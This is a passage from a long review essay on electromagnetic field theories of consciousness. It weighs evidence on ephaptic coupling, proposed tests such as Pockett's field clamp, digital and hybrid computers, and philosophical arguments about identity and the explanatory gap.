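The brain's own fields are often as strong as the ones that affect slices. *Weak Sinusoidal Electric Fields Entrain Spontaneous Ca Transients in the Dendritic Tufts* collects measurements from behaving animals, mostly from the hippocampus:

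| Activity | Field strength (mV/mm) |
|---|---|
| Gamma rhythm | 0.5 |
| Slow oscillation | 1.2 |
| Ripples (very fast bursts in the hippocampus) | 1–2 |
| Theta rhythm | 2–4 |
| Sharp waves (large, brief events in the hippocampus) | up to 8–14 |

Gamma, the rhythm that many field theorists associate with the details of experience, has the weakest field here. In the 2011 experiment, a 30 Hz field had to be about 11 times stronger than this gamma field to have a clear effect. Lee and colleagues found more sensitivity to fast fields, so the gap may be smaller.

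The voltage of a large pyramidal cell fluctuates by 0.2 to 0.4 millivolts even without synaptic input, and in a living brain, synapses add far larger fluctuations. An ephaptic shift of a few tenths of a millivolt could still matter if it acts on many neurons at once and keeps a steady rhythm, because random fluctuations tend to cancel out across a population.

Experiments on living animals suggest that weak fields can affect neurons despite this noise. *Transcranial alternating current stimulation entrains alpha oscillations* reports that applied fields below 0.5 mV/mm entrained neurons in three ferrets. In macaques, *Neuronal effects of epicranial current stimulation in macaque cortex* (2025) found that stronger fields produced more entrainment at both 10 and 40 cycles per second, but only when the researchers spread the current widely, not when they focused it.

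In *Low frequency transcranial electrical stimulation does not entrain sleep rhythms*, researchers passed current through patients' heads, recorded from electrodes inside the skull, and found that sleep rhythms did not follow the current. But the field between the electrodes peaked at 0.16 mV/mm, about a third of Fröhlich and McCormick's threshold, and the researchers attribute the failure to weak fields. We can infer little from this result about the brain's own slow oscillations, which produce fields several times stronger.

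All these fields came from outside. Researchers can't simply switch off the brain's own field to see what changes, because that would also stop the currents that produce it. In 2023, Dimitris Pinotsis of City, University of London, and Earl Miller of MIT instead used a model to calculate the field from recordings of monkeys remembering a location, then looked for statistical signs that it influenced the neurons. They didn't alter the field, and an unrecorded neural influence could look like an effect of the field in a statistical test, so Hunt and MacIver overstate the result when they call it direct evidence that fields help form memory networks.

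Simulations have a related weakness. In *Can ephapticity contribute to the brain complexity?*, Cunha, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared model networks, mostly of 100 neurons, with and without ephaptic coupling. The coupling made a network's combined activity more complex when synapses were weak, but less complex when they were strong.

Cunha and colleagues modelled neurons as simple spheres, which produce no field outside themselves, so they added the coupling by hand. They used a current that pulls each neuron's voltage towards the others', more strongly between close neighbours. The same kind of equation would describe a direct link through a gap junction. The simulation shows that an extra connection between neighbours can change a network's behaviour, but not that a real field provides that connection.

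### Travelling waves

Some recent theories of brain function give an important role to travelling waves, which are easy to confuse with electromagnetic waves. In *Traveling waves across scales*, Dugué and Chavane (2025) define travelling waves as neural activity that moves across the cortex. They propose that similar-looking waves at different scales have different mechanisms but perform the same basic computation.

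Cortical waves can arise because neurons activate one another through synapses with a delay, much as people in a stadium wave stand up shortly after their neighbours do. They can also arise because neighbouring groups of neurons oscillate slightly out of step. The neurons' electric field moves with the wave but need not drive it. Hippocampal waves that cross a cut in the tissue are an exception, because the field seems to carry the activity across.

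A theory that explains perception or thought by travelling waves is a theory about neural activity unless the field itself is part of the explanation. Evidence that such waves matter doesn't support an electromagnetic field theory, even if researchers detect the waves with EEG.

### One neuron in a hundred

Evidence on ephaptic coupling also bears on McFadden's estimate that fewer than one neuron in a hundred is receptive to the field at any moment. He divides a 1-millivolt shift by a 130-millivolt range, which gives about 0.8 per cent. This assumes that neurons' voltages are spread evenly over the whole range, but neurons spend nearly all their time between rest and the firing threshold. They reach much of the range only during a spike, which lasts about a millisecond. If their voltages were spread evenly over 20 millivolts instead, a 1-millivolt shift would affect 5 per cent of them.

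McFadden also assumes the largest shift, whereas most shifts in the slice experiments were a few tenths of a millivolt or less. With a shift of 0.15 millivolts and a range of 20 millivolts, the figure falls back to about 0.8 per cent. His estimate is therefore a reasonable order of magnitude, but only because two errors roughly cancel.

More importantly, the estimate describes a single moment, and different neurons are receptive at different moments. Every neuron that fires has to pass through the last millivolt below its threshold. If its voltage climbs by a tenth of a millivolt each millisecond, it spends 10 milliseconds there before each spike. A neuron that fires three times a second is then receptive for only 3 per cent of the time, but a field could slightly shift the timing of every spike.

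This makes the field's influence wider than McFadden's figure suggests, but no more detailed. His theory requires the field to carry the content of an experience, such as the colour and shape of a bus, to neurons that control action or memory. The slice experiments show neurons following the rhythm of a simple oscillation. A shared rhythm can help neurons fire together without carrying information about what a person sees.

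Hunt replies that fields don't need to send messages from point to point, because nerve fibres already do that. In his view, fields integrate activity across many neurons, and the detail comes from their timing, their frequencies and the different responses of different cells. Lee and colleagues found that the same field affected different types of cell differently, which supports the last point. But if nerve fibres carry the specific messages, they also carry much of what distinguishes one experience from another. McFadden would have to show that the field adds something to this content, and no experiment has yet done so.

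### Pockett's idle field

Pockett accepts that conscious fields may not drive behaviour. McFadden says this is a change from her 2000 book, and objects that her new position turns consciousness into a ghost in the machine. Pockett's main reason is Libet's finding that the readiness potential, a slow change in EEG voltage leading up to a movement, begins before people report deciding to move. Libet's volunteers moved a wrist whenever they felt like it while watching a spot go round a clock face, and afterwards reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge.

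If the brain has started the movement before the person feels any urge, the urge can't have started it. McFadden replies that an event can be a cause even though it has causes of its own. The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, for example, helped cause the First World War, though earlier events had led to it. McFadden also points out that the same problem faces anyone who identifies consciousness with neural activity, since unconscious neural activity must come before the conscious kind.

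The reply is sound but incomplete. Libet's timing shows that the conscious urge was not the first step, but the urge could still have been a necessary later one. The readiness potential also may not be a decision. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues showed that random fluctuations in brain activity could produce a similar curve. If people move when a fluctuation crosses a threshold, averaging many trials aligned to the moment of movement will show a slow rise beforehand, even though nothing had been decided when the rise began.

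Even if the field had no effect on neurons, people's reports could still be reliable. A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Similarly, neurons could produce both the field and the words "I see red", which would make the words a good guide to the field. But the words would be just as good a guide if the experience belonged to the neurons and the field were merely a by-product. Pockett would also have to explain why pain accompanies damage and pleasure often accompanies food. If feelings have no effects, evolution could not have favoured this match directly, and the match would have to follow from whatever links each field pattern to its feeling.

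The ephaptic experiments raise a problem for her position. If an experience is identical to a field pattern, it has whatever effects the pattern has, and ordinary brain fields appear strong enough to change the timing of spikes. She could reply that the conscious patterns are too weak or too fine to do this, or that small changes in timing make no difference to behaviour. Either reply might be true, but she would now need evidence for it.

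Hunt draws a much stronger conclusion from the same experiments. He thinks they refute the objection that fields are mere by-products, and that the field may even dominate the neurons. His reply to the objection is fair for fields in general, but the claim about dominance doesn't follow from experiments in which fields slightly shifted the timing of spikes and left their number unchanged.

An effect on firing does not show that the field is experience. Temperature also changes how neurons fire, and nobody thinks the brain's temperature is experience. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on neurons can accept ephaptic coupling as one more way for neurons to influence each other. Some of the clearest effects occur in slices of brain tissue during a rhythm typical of deep sleep, where few people would expect any experience. McFadden can exclude these cases because he requires the field's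 influence to reach action or reportable memory, but then the difference between a conscious field and an unconscious one is which neurons it acts on.

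## What evidence could tell the field apart from the neurons

The brain's electromagnetic field can shift the timing of spikes, but it could do that without being conscious experience. To support a field theory over a theory about neurons, researchers need a result that only the field theory predicts. Field theorists mostly cite correlations between the field and awareness, and theories about neurons predict nearly all of these too.

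### Synchrony, echoes and the P300 wave

McFadden (2023) writes in *Consciousness* that field theories arose mainly to explain why awareness goes with synchronous firing. The brain's field mostly reflects neurons that fire together, so if the field is conscious, synchrony should accompany awareness. McFadden says theories about neurons incorporate this link without predicting it.

But synchrony also matters to neurons. Suppose a neuron needs another 10 millivolts to fire, and each signal it receives adds 1 millivolt that fades within 20 milliseconds. Twelve signals arriving almost together will make it fire. The same twelve spread evenly over a quarter of a second will never raise its voltage by much more than 1 millivolt. *A new variant of the electromagnetic field theory of consciousness* (Strupp, 2024) also describes the neuroscientist Pascal Fries's theory that brain areas communicate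 best when their rhythms are in phase. The signals in Fries's theory travel along nerve fibres.

The evidence linking synchrony to awareness is also weaker than it looks. McFadden says that in a 1996 experiment by Andreas Kreiter and Wolf Singer on awake macaques, neurons synchronized when the animal attended to a stimulus. But the experiment mainly compared different stimuli. Pairs of neurons tended to fire together when one moving bar activated both, and much less when two bars moving in different directions activated them. This links synchrony to features of a single object, not to awareness. In 1999 another team reported that long-distance synchrony accompanied the perception of faces. According to Pockett, later researchers could repeat this only with a reference electrode on the nose, which picked up tiny eye movements.

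Better evidence comes from the brain's response to a magnetic pulse. In 2013 Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and colleagues applied pulses through the skull, recorded the responses with EEG, and scored each response higher the less a computer could compress it. A response compresses well if it stays in one place or is the same everywhere, so a high score requires one that is both widespread and varied. Scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.67 in healthy, awake people and from 0.12 to 0.31 in people in dreamless sleep or under anaesthesia.

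Poom suggests that these echoes may come directly from the physical basis of consciousness. But the pulse makes neurons fire, and this activity then spreads along their connections. In deep sleep, neurons in the cortex tend to fall silent soon after firing, which cuts the echo short. Casali's team drew on integrated information theory to design the measure, and Poom accepts that the results also fit theories in which the thalamus and cortex broadcast information.

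Poom also cites the P300, a positive EEG wave that peaks 300 milliseconds or more after a stimulus. Recurrent activity in the visual system starts after 100 to 150 milliseconds, but people may be unable to report even a fully attended stimulus for up to about 450 milliseconds. He concludes that the P300 matches the start of experience better than recurrent activity does. Global workspace theory also predicts this, because on that theory the wave is a sign that neurons have broadcast the stimulus across the brain. The late timing would also be evidence against Pockett's view, which links visual experience to feedback that reaches early visual areas after 100 to 200 milliseconds.

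In 2020 Michael Cohen and colleagues found that the P300 disappeared when people saw a stimulus clearly but didn't have to report it. The wave may therefore reflect what people do with an experience, such as reporting it, rather than the start of the experience.

### A steadier field behind a memory

The neurons that hold a memory can change from one trial to the next, which researchers call representational drift. In 2022 Pinotsis and Miller looked for something stable in electrode recordings from the brains of monkeys that were remembering where a target had appeared. They used a model to estimate the activity of patches of cortex and then the electric field that activity would produce. The estimated field carried information about the remembered location and was more stable across trials than the neural activity.

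McFadden calls the stable fields that Pinotsis and Miller reported a considerable challenge to all neural theories. He says that EEG detected these fields, but the electrodes were inside the brain, and Pinotsis and Miller used a model to calculate the fields from the estimated neural activity. The calculated fields therefore can't contain information that the estimated activity lacked.

A total is also usually steadier than its parts. If 10,000 neurons each vary independently by 50 per cent from trial to trial, their combined activity varies by only 0.5 per cent. The field is such a total, but so is the input that one neuron receives from thousands of others. A fairer comparison would test whether the field is still more stable than neural activity summed over the same area.

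McFadden also argues more generally for the field. Many firing patterns could produce the same EEG signal. If experience depended on firing, he reasons, some of those patterns would be unconscious, and EEG would match experience poorly. He concludes that only a conscious field guarantees a consistently high correlation between EEG and experience. But many different fields inside the brain also produce the same signal at the scalp, so the argument counts against the field too. The correlation also has exceptions. Strupp mentions alpha coma, in which a patient with severe brain damage is unconscious but has a widespread alpha rhythm. In healthy people, alpha rhythm accompanies relaxed wakefulness.

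*Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality* (Sanfey, 2023) reviews much of the same evidence and concludes that it indicates some role for fields, but doesn't prove that experience lies in them rather than in the systems that produce them. To settle that, an experimenter would have to change the field without changing the neurons.

### Adding a field, or cancelling one

Pockett makes three predictions. Adding a spatially uniform field should leave experience unchanged. Adding the exact inverse of a conscious pattern should abolish the experience, and preventing the field from forming while the synapses keep working should do the same.

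She considers the first prediction already confirmed. People live among phones, power lines and hair-dryers without any effect on their consciousness, and MRI magnets at most make people see an occasional flicker of light. But theories about neurons predict this too, because phone and broadcast signals oscillate far too fast for neurons to follow, and household appliances produce only very weak electric fields inside the head.

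A stronger uniform field would be a better test, but it would shift the voltage at the ends of pyramidal cells, which might change their firing. It would also be a problem for Pockett's hypothesis that a conscious field is negative at the cortex's surface and positive deeper down. Suppose the surface is half a millivolt more negative than the bottom of the cortex, 2.5 millimetres below. A uniform field of 1 mV/mm pointing downwards would make the surface 2 millivolts more positive than the bottom. This would remove the pattern she considers necessary, yet she predicts no change in experience. She could define the pattern by where current enters and leaves the fluid, which the added field doesn't directly alter, but then she would be describing the neurons' currents.

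The inverse pattern is much harder to produce. The potential in the fluid depends on the currents crossing the membranes:

$$\sigma\nabla^2\phi = -s$$

Here φ is the potential, σ is the tissue's conductivity, and *s* is the current entering the fluid per unit of volume, which is negative where current leaves. The term ∇²φ measures how the potential at a point differs from the potential immediately around it. To cancel the field throughout a patch of cortex, an experimenter would have to add a potential of −φ everywhere in it, which by the same equation requires an added current of −*s*. Electrodes would have to remove current wherever a membrane releases it and supply current wherever a membrane takes it in.

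Electrodes outside the patch can't do this because they only drive current through it. Pockett accepts that her second prediction can't be tested in practice because nobody knows the exact pattern for any experience or how to generate one. Barrett adds that researchers can't record the brain's full three-dimensional field, only samples much coarser than its finest detail.

### Pockett's clamp

Pockett thinks the third prediction is testable now. One electrode would measure the potential in the fluid, and an amplifier would feed in the current needed to hold it at zero. A single fine electrode could also do both by switching rapidly between measuring and feeding in current. She suggests starting in the sensory area that handles the stimulus, ideally with separate clamps in the upper and lower layers. After work on animals, researchers could try it in people, who could say whether an experience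 had gone. She argues that the chance of relieving chronic pain would ethically justify the tests in people.

She expects the synapses to keep working because most of the channels that respond to transmitters aren't sensitive to voltage. The current needed to hold the clamp would show whether she was right. But the flow through an open channel still depends on the voltage across the membrane. If the clamp removes half a millivolt outside part of a dendrite, the membrane voltage there changes by about the same amount, which is as large as many of the ephaptic shifts that alter spike timing. The clamp current would show a change in the total flow but not which cells had fired.

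The clamp would also reach very little tissue. Pockett suggests tips about 5 micrometres across for recording. If a tip of that size holds the potential at zero where it touches the fluid, its correction falls to 5 per cent of its value at the tip only 50 micrometres from its centre. She sees this precision as an advantage, but she also expects the patterns that distinguish experiences to vary over 1 to 3 millimetres, so one clamp might leave most of a pattern intact. If the patient still felt the stimulus, the clamp might have missed the relevant part of the pattern.

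In *The “Actor Framework” for artificial consciousness*, Percy, Parra-Hinojosa and colleagues reviewed 21 electromagnetic field theories and found that 16 described at least one specific mechanism. They rated Pockett's mechanism as the most detailed, but no experiment had directly tested and confirmed any of the mechanisms.

### Changing the timing

McFadden suggests applying fields with the same strength and structure as an animal's own but in opposite phase, to see whether its behaviour changes. In people, he proposes using light-controlled neurons to shift the timing of signals while someone looks at the drawing that can look like either a vase or two faces. The neurons would fire at the same rates, but their fields would add up or cancel differently. He says that field theories predict a switch in what the person sees, and that all neural theories predict no switch. He overlooks neural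 theories in which timing matters. Two neurons that fire together affect a third differently than two that fire in turn, whether or not there is a field.

A 2014 experiment by Daniel Strüber and colleagues has the same ambiguity. Participants watched dots that can appear to move either horizontally or vertically. Seeing horizontal motion requires the brain to combine information from both hemispheres. When the researchers applied currents at 40 cycles per second in opposite phase to the two sides of the head, people saw vertical motion more of the time. The currents may have disrupted a field that unites the hemispheres or the timing of neurons on each side. Strupp argues that this problem affects every kind of external stimulation, since nobody can rule out a direct effect on the neurons.

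Percy and colleagues suggest observing the brain instead. If McFadden is right, people should feel more in control of their actions when the field has a stronger effect on their neurons. For example, in the 200 milliseconds before someone freely moves a finger, the field in the motor cortex should be strong enough to influence firing. But a strong field requires synchronized neural activity, so theories that emphasize synchrony could predict the same result.

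### Plates, shields and an isolated slab

Joachim Keppler's theory requires brain tissue to resonate with the fluctuations that remain in an electromagnetic field at its lowest energy. Percy and colleagues describe his test, in which researchers would surround a group of tiny columns in the touch area of the cortex with thin, perfectly conducting plates. Keppler expects the plates to block the resonance without affecting neural activity. If he is right, the person should feel nothing when something touches the corresponding part of the body.

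The columns are only about 30 micrometres wide, so inserting plates around them would almost certainly cut dendrites, nerve fibres and small blood vessels. This damage could easily cause numbness. Insulating plates of the same shape would be a useful control. If only the conducting plates caused numbness, and the enclosed neurons still responded normally, damage would be an unlikely explanation. But metal plates would also change the ordinary currents in the fluid, so the result would not point specifically to Keppler's resonance.

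Strupp proposes that surgeons operating on an awake patient's brain slide a shielding membrane into the gap between the hemispheres, without cutting anything. If experience depends on a field that spans the whole brain, he predicts that the membrane would disturb consciousness or perhaps even split it. A theory based only on nerve connections predicts no effect. However, pressure on the brain could also disturb the patient, and a negative result might not refute McFadden. According to Strupp, McFadden suspects that electromagnetic waves pass between the hemispheres through the corpus callosum, which the membrane would leave intact.

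Other evidence that Strupp cites makes a negative result likely. After surgeons cut the connections between the hemispheres, the large slow waves of deep sleep are no longer synchronized between them, and epileptic seizures stop spreading from one to the other. If the strongest rhythms of the cortex can't coordinate the hemispheres through the field, weaker rhythms are unlikely to do so. This also counts against Poom's suggestion that slow rhythms in the field link the separated hemispheres.

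Barrett considers a slab of cortex that produces an experience but has lost its outgoing nerve connections. He says that Libet, Pockett and McFadden all expect that the person could still report the experience, because the slab's field joins the larger field around it. Libet did propose such an experiment in 1994. But the description fits Pockett's 2012 paper poorly, because she argues there that conscious fields are too local to reach the neurons that drive behaviour.

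Barrett replies that the laws of physics rule out such a report. The brain has no field apart from the one its own activity generates, so cutting the connections changes the field and therefore the experience. This claim is a little too strong, because slow waves in slices of hippocampus can cross a narrow cut, but that is far from showing that a field could carry a report of what someone feels.

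If a person could accurately describe stimuli delivered only to an isolated slab, that would be striking evidence that a field carries the content of experience. Researchers could conclude much less if the person reported nothing, because the slab might be unconscious or might have an experience that cannot affect what the person says.

### The same wiring with a different field

Another approach is to keep a network's connections and change its layout. The extreme case is Poom's imaginary network, whose neurons are scattered through the Earth's volume and linked by optical fibres. His figures are slightly optimistic, because light takes about 64 milliseconds to cross the Earth's diameter through a fibre, longer than many nerve signals take to cross the brain. A much smaller sphere would shorten the delay enough and still keep the neurons electrically isolated from one another.

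Poom expects the network to lack a unified experience because it has no shared field. If engineers copied only the brain's synapses, the network would lose the small timing shifts that ephaptic coupling causes, so it might behave differently from the brain. A theory about neurons could also predict that difference. If the engineers added signals to reproduce the shifts, the network would behave just like the brain and would describe a unified experience whether or not it had one.

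Mutant mice called reelers offer a rough natural version of this comparison. Cells that normally form separate layers in the cortex are mixed together at all depths, which should greatly alter the electromagnetic field. In 2015 Justyna Pielecka-Fortuna and colleagues found that the mice's visual cortex still contained an orderly map of the visual field. The mice had normal basic vision but did worse at harder tasks, such as telling the orientation of lines. Anyone who ties conscious vision to layered fields has to explain how so much vision survives, though unconscious processing might account for some of it. The wiring is also somewhat altered, so the result doesn't favor either theory.

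### Computers and the evolved chip

Digital computers are a more practical case. McFadden (2025), in *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, argues that they aren't conscious because engineers work hard to stop the fields of different components from interfering. He means stray fields, since an ordinary transistor uses an electric field to control a current. According to his 2023 paper, a demonstrably conscious conventional computer would immediately falsify his theory. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, class McFadden's argument among the objections that make digital consciousness strictly impossible, not just difficult to achieve.

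Pockett thinks hardware could produce consciousness by generating a field with the right three-dimensional shape. On her theory, a device that only played back a field recorded from someone's brain could therefore be conscious. McFadden would also require the field to influence what the device does.

In 2025 McFadden proposed a hybrid computer that his theory predicts would be conscious. Its digital circuits would generate fields, the fields would interfere with one another, and sensors would let the resulting field alter the circuits. But a conventional computer could simulate the fields and sensors closely enough to give the same answers. If the hybrid output a claim to be conscious, the simulation would too, although McFadden's theory implies that only the hybrid's claim would be true.

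McFadden also links consciousness to general intelligence, which is easier to test. He doubts that conventional computers can work out how to free a rope from a bicycle wheel or see what is wrong with the impossible triangle. AI models running on ordinary digital chips can now explain both. This undermines the link but not necessarily the claim about consciousness. In 2023 McFadden wrote that intelligence doesn't depend on what a system is made of and that electronic circuits can provide it.

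He finds a precedent for his design in an experiment that Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex published in 1996. Thompson used a chip whose connections a program could rearrange. He started with random arrangements and repeatedly selected and varied those that were better at telling two tones apart. After 5,000 generations, the chip distinguished the tones well. Some of its working parts had no wired path to the output, yet the chip performed worse without them.

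These parts must have influenced the others through some physical effect that a circuit diagram leaves out, perhaps electromagnetic coupling, as McFadden suggests, or a disturbance in the shared power supply. Either way, the experiment supports his view that natural selection could exploit useful field effects between neurons, but it doesn't connect those effects with experience. If a field did influence the chip's output, the chip would meet one of McFadden's conditions for consciousness, yet few people would think it heard the tones. He can reply that its field is too simple to contain a thought, but Percy and colleagues note that he hasn't said which measure of complexity to use.

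### The limits of report

Suppose Pockett's clamp removes the field from the part of a patient's cortex that handles touch on her hand, without changing how any neuron fires. A researcher touches her hand and asks whether she felt it. She says yes, because the neurons controlling her speech fire as they would have without the clamp, but if Pockett is right, she didn't feel the touch.

Pockett says that conscious fields don't directly cause behaviour, but she also expects patients to report that the clamp has removed an experience. Both can be true only if the field affects behaviour indirectly, for example by influencing nearby neurons that pass the effect on. In that case, the clamp changes what neurons do, and anyone who thinks experience depends on neurons can attribute the loss to that change. If the clamp changed the field without changing what neurons do, the patients' reports would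 stay the same.

McFadden's theory is easier to refute because he claims the field influences speech and deliberate action. If researchers could block that influence and people still spoke and acted normally, he would be wrong. If blocking it disrupted speech, they would know the field helps to produce reports, but not that the field is conscious.

Theories about neurons face a similar problem, which Adrien Doerig and colleagues presented in 2019 in their "unfolding argument". In a recurrent network, signals loop back to earlier parts, while in a feedforward network they travel in one direction only. A feedforward network with extra parts in place of the loops can in principle give the same outputs as any recurrent network for the same inputs. Researchers judge whether someone is conscious from outputs such as speech and button presses, which would be the same for both networks. Doerig and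 colleagues conclude that theories that say consciousness requires recurrence are either false or beyond scientific testing.

Campero and colleagues describe a small example from integrated information theory. Three networks, each with three units, count inputs in exactly the same way and produce an output after the eighth. Although their counting would not reveal any difference, the theory assigns one a high score for consciousness, another a lower score, and the third a score of zero as a whole because it splits into smaller systems.

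McFadden says that this argument doesn't affect field theories because they don't depend on recurrence, and that recurrent and feedforward networks might even produce identical fields. This answers the argument as Doerig and colleagues stated it, but the same reasoning can be applied to fields. The scattered network can match a brain's outputs without producing the same field, just as a feedforward network can match a recurrent network's outputs without having its loops.

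A defender of either kind of theory can reply that researchers should first test it on ordinary people, whose reports they have reason to trust, and then apply it to stranger systems. Scientists often reason this way about things they can't observe directly. But a field theory and a neural theory could make the same predictions about every ordinary person and still make different ones about the scattered network.

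Pockett says that if the clamp abolished an experience, the simplest explanation would be that the field is the experience, although the field could still be a correlate of something unknown. But if the field has no effect on what people say, it is simpler to place the experience in the neurons. They already explain the reports, and this avoids adding a separate conscious field that happens to match those reports.

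## Whether identifying experience with a field explains it

Suppose experiments showed that a certain electromagnetic field pattern occurs whenever someone sees red and at no other time, that imposing the pattern makes people see red, and that removing it stops them from seeing red. Pockett would conclude that the pattern and the experience are the same thing. Someone could accept this evidence and still ask why that pattern should be the experience of red, or any experience at all.

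### Pockett's comparison with atoms

Pockett's critics ask what gives a particular spatial pattern the features of an experience, such as a felt quality. She replies that they might as well ask a physicist what gives an arrangement of atoms the features of matter. She thinks hardly anyone would ask that question, and that it would baffle the physicist.

Pockett thinks the idea of atoms seems natural only because people have grown up with it, although the evidence for it is very good. Someone in 14th-century China would have wanted to know why a solid rock should consist of tiny, invisible bits of energy. She says intuition can be trained, so if the field theory survives testing as well as atomism did, people will stop asking why it is true. She compares the current evidence for the field theory to the evidence for atoms in the late 17th century, when Newton and Boyle were working.

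She is right that a theory's strangeness is poor evidence against it. But people do ask how arrangements of atoms give matter its features, and physicists can tell them. Diamond and graphite are both pure carbon. In diamond, each atom bonds to four neighbours in a rigid three-dimensional network, which makes the crystal hard. In graphite, the atoms form flat sheets that attract each other only weakly, so the sheets slide apart and a pencil leaves a mark. Physicists could also tell the sceptic in 14th-century China that a rock feels solid because its electrons and those in a hand resist being pushed into the same space.

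Atomism became familiar, but it also let people work out why matter behaves as it does, which familiarity alone doesn't do. Physicists grew used to Newton's idea that the Sun pulls on the Earth across empty space, but had no good account of how it did so until Einstein.

Pockett thinks the privacy of experience is easy to explain, because the field patterns fade within a few millimetres and so no other person can share them. But an electrode inside a pattern can record it, and the researcher who reads the recording doesn't feel what the patient feels. The field's short reach therefore doesn't explain why someone must have the pattern in her own brain to feel it.

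### From Place and Smart to Pockett

Pockett presents her theory as an identity theory and compares it with those of the philosophers U. T. Place (1956), Herbert Feigl (1958) and J. J. C. Smart (1959), who identified experiences with brain processes. Place compared this to identifying lightning with a motion of electric charges, which nobody could discover by thinking about the meaning of "lightning". Similarly, the fact that people can describe their experiences without knowing anything about brains doesn't show that experiences aren't brain processes. Pockett's theory differs from Place's in requiring only the right field, which need not come from a brain.

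According to Chalmers, Place and Smart saw that an identity claim has to be justified. They supported theirs with a "topic-neutral" analysis, which describes an experience without saying what it is made of. On this analysis, to have an orange sensation is to be in the sort of state that orange things normally cause. If scientists find a brain state that fits this description, they have shown why that state counts as the sensation. Chalmers thinks the analysis fails because there is more to seeing orange than being in a state with certain causes.

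The analysis would not help Pockett much in any case. Orange things cause activity in neurons and affect the brain's field only through that activity, so the description fits both the activity and the field. If the description also includes the sensation's usual effects, such as saying "orange", it fits the neural activity better, because Pockett thinks conscious fields don't directly cause behaviour. She would do better to rely on evidence that the field and the experience always occur together, as many later identity theorists do for brain states.

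### What follows from H2O

Philosophers' usual example of a justified identity is water and H2O. In *The Reductive Explanation of Boiling Water in Levine's Explanatory Gap Argument*, Seeger sets out what explaining boiling requires. The molecules in liquid H2O attract one another and move at different speeds. Some of the fastest ones near the surface escape into the air, which is evaporation. As the liquid gets hotter, more molecules have enough energy to escape, and the vapour pressure rises. When it equals atmospheric pressure, bubbles of vapour can grow inside the liquid and burst at the surface.

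This account also covers cases that nobody used to build it. At the top of Everest, the air pressure is about a third of that at sea level, so bubbles form at a lower temperature, and water boils at about 70 °C.

The molecules can also explain why water flows. They are close together, so even great pressure barely reduces the volume, but they can roll over one another, so the liquid takes the shape of its container. Seeger takes this explanation from the philosopher Ansgar Beckermann. Water dissolves salt because the oxygen end of each H2O molecule is slightly negative and the hydrogen end slightly positive. The molecules surround the charged atoms of a salt crystal, with oxygen towards the sodium and hydrogen towards the chlorine, and carry them off into the liquid.

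The identity itself can then be derived:

1. H2O boils at 100 °C at sea level, flows at room temperature, dissolves salt, and so on.
2. "Water" means whatever substance around here does these things.
3. Therefore, water is H2O.

Nobody has to assume the conclusion, because it follows from the chemistry and the meaning of a word.

Seeger warns that this derivation depends on statements that philosophers rarely write out. A theory of molecules contains no words such as "boiling" or "liquid", so someone must add that bubbles of vapour bursting at the surface count as boiling, or that a substance whose molecules roll over one another will take the shape of its container. Beckermann thinks anyone who understands the words can see that such statements are true. But Seeger points out that the derivation risks becoming circular if the only reason to accept them is that they lead to good explanations.

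### What follows from a field pattern

Let R be the field pattern for seeing red, and suppose researchers have also found the patterns for orange, blue and every other colour. They could try to derive several features of the experience:

- **Similarity.** If R differs less from the orange pattern than from the blue one, this might explain why red looks more like orange than like blue. But patterns can differ in frequency, strength or shape, and a researcher who picks whichever measure fits people's judgements has only described those judgements again. An explanation needs a measure chosen in advance that also gets new colours right.
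- **Intensity.** A stronger field might go with a more vivid red. The physics doesn't settle this, since a stronger field could just as well go with a larger patch of the same red. Once researchers add a rule that links strength to vividness, though, they can predict how vivid a red will look when the field changes.
- **Timing.** If R is the experience, the two must start and stop together. This follows from the identity without any further assumption, and a reliable delay between them would refute it.

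These would be achievements, and a theory with a good measure of similarity would explain part of the structure of experience. But none of this would explain why R feels like anything. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist called Mary who knows all the physical facts about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. From complete measurements of R, she could work out when someone would see red, how vivid it would be and which colours it would resemble, but apparently not how red looks.

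Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, makes a similar point about apples and cucumbers. Looking at a ripe apple involves different physical processes from looking at a cucumber, but he finds it just as easy to imagine each process with the other's colour. A field theorist could answer part of this, because the colours people see are not arranged symmetrically. The most vivid yellow is light and the most vivid blue is dark, for example, so swapping them would disturb their relations to black and white. With enough detail, there might be only one way to match field patterns to colours while preserving all the similarities.

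That would explain why R goes with red rather than green if R goes with some colour experience, but not why R goes with any colour experience at all. A spreadsheet of people's similarity judgements has the same structure, and nobody thinks it experiences colour.

### Kripke's argument and Levine's gap

The philosopher Saul Kripke thought that the difference between experience and water counted against the truth of such identities. Levine restates Kripke's argument with the standard example of pain and the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. Their firing stands in for whatever physical state pain might be.

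If water is H2O, it could not have been anything else, because nothing could fail to be itself. Kripke says that people who think they can imagine water that isn't H2O are really imagining a different liquid that looks and behaves like water. The same explanation doesn't work for pain, because a feeling that seems exactly like pain is pain. Someone who imagines pain without C-fibre firing therefore can't be imagining something else that only seems like pain. Kripke concludes that pain and C-fibre firing could occur separately, so they are not the same thing.

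Kripke's argument applies unchanged to fields. It seems possible to imagine someone who sees red without R, and anything that looks to her exactly like seeing red is seeing red. If Kripke is right, R is not the experience, even if the two correlate perfectly.

Levine thinks this goes too far, because what people can imagine depends on how they think, and some of it may be impossible. But in *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, he argues that the contrast with water still matters. People can imagine another liquid behaving like water, but he thinks they can't imagine H2O failing to do so while the rest of chemistry stays the same. They can, however, easily imagine C-fibres firing without pain. He concludes that chemistry explains everything about water that needs explaining, while the facts about C-fibres don't explain why their firing hurts. This explanatory gap is compatible with pain being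 a physical state, although Levine has since moved away from that view, according to Closer to Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*.

Levine also concludes that evidence from human beings cannot settle which physical states pain is identical to, a result that is especially awkward for field theorists. He imagines aliens who behave exactly as people do when in pain but have valves in place of C-fibres. Everything researchers could learn from human beings fits both the claim that pain is the firing of C-fibres alone and the claim that it is either the firing of C-fibres or the opening of valves.

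Similarly, seeing red might be R wherever it occurs, R only when living cells produce it, or any physical process with the same structure as R. Pockett's theory implies the first, but even perfect evidence from human volunteers would fit all three. If researchers could derive the experience from the field, as they can derive boiling from the behaviour of molecules, they would know which features of the field were essential.

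### Whether an identity needs explaining

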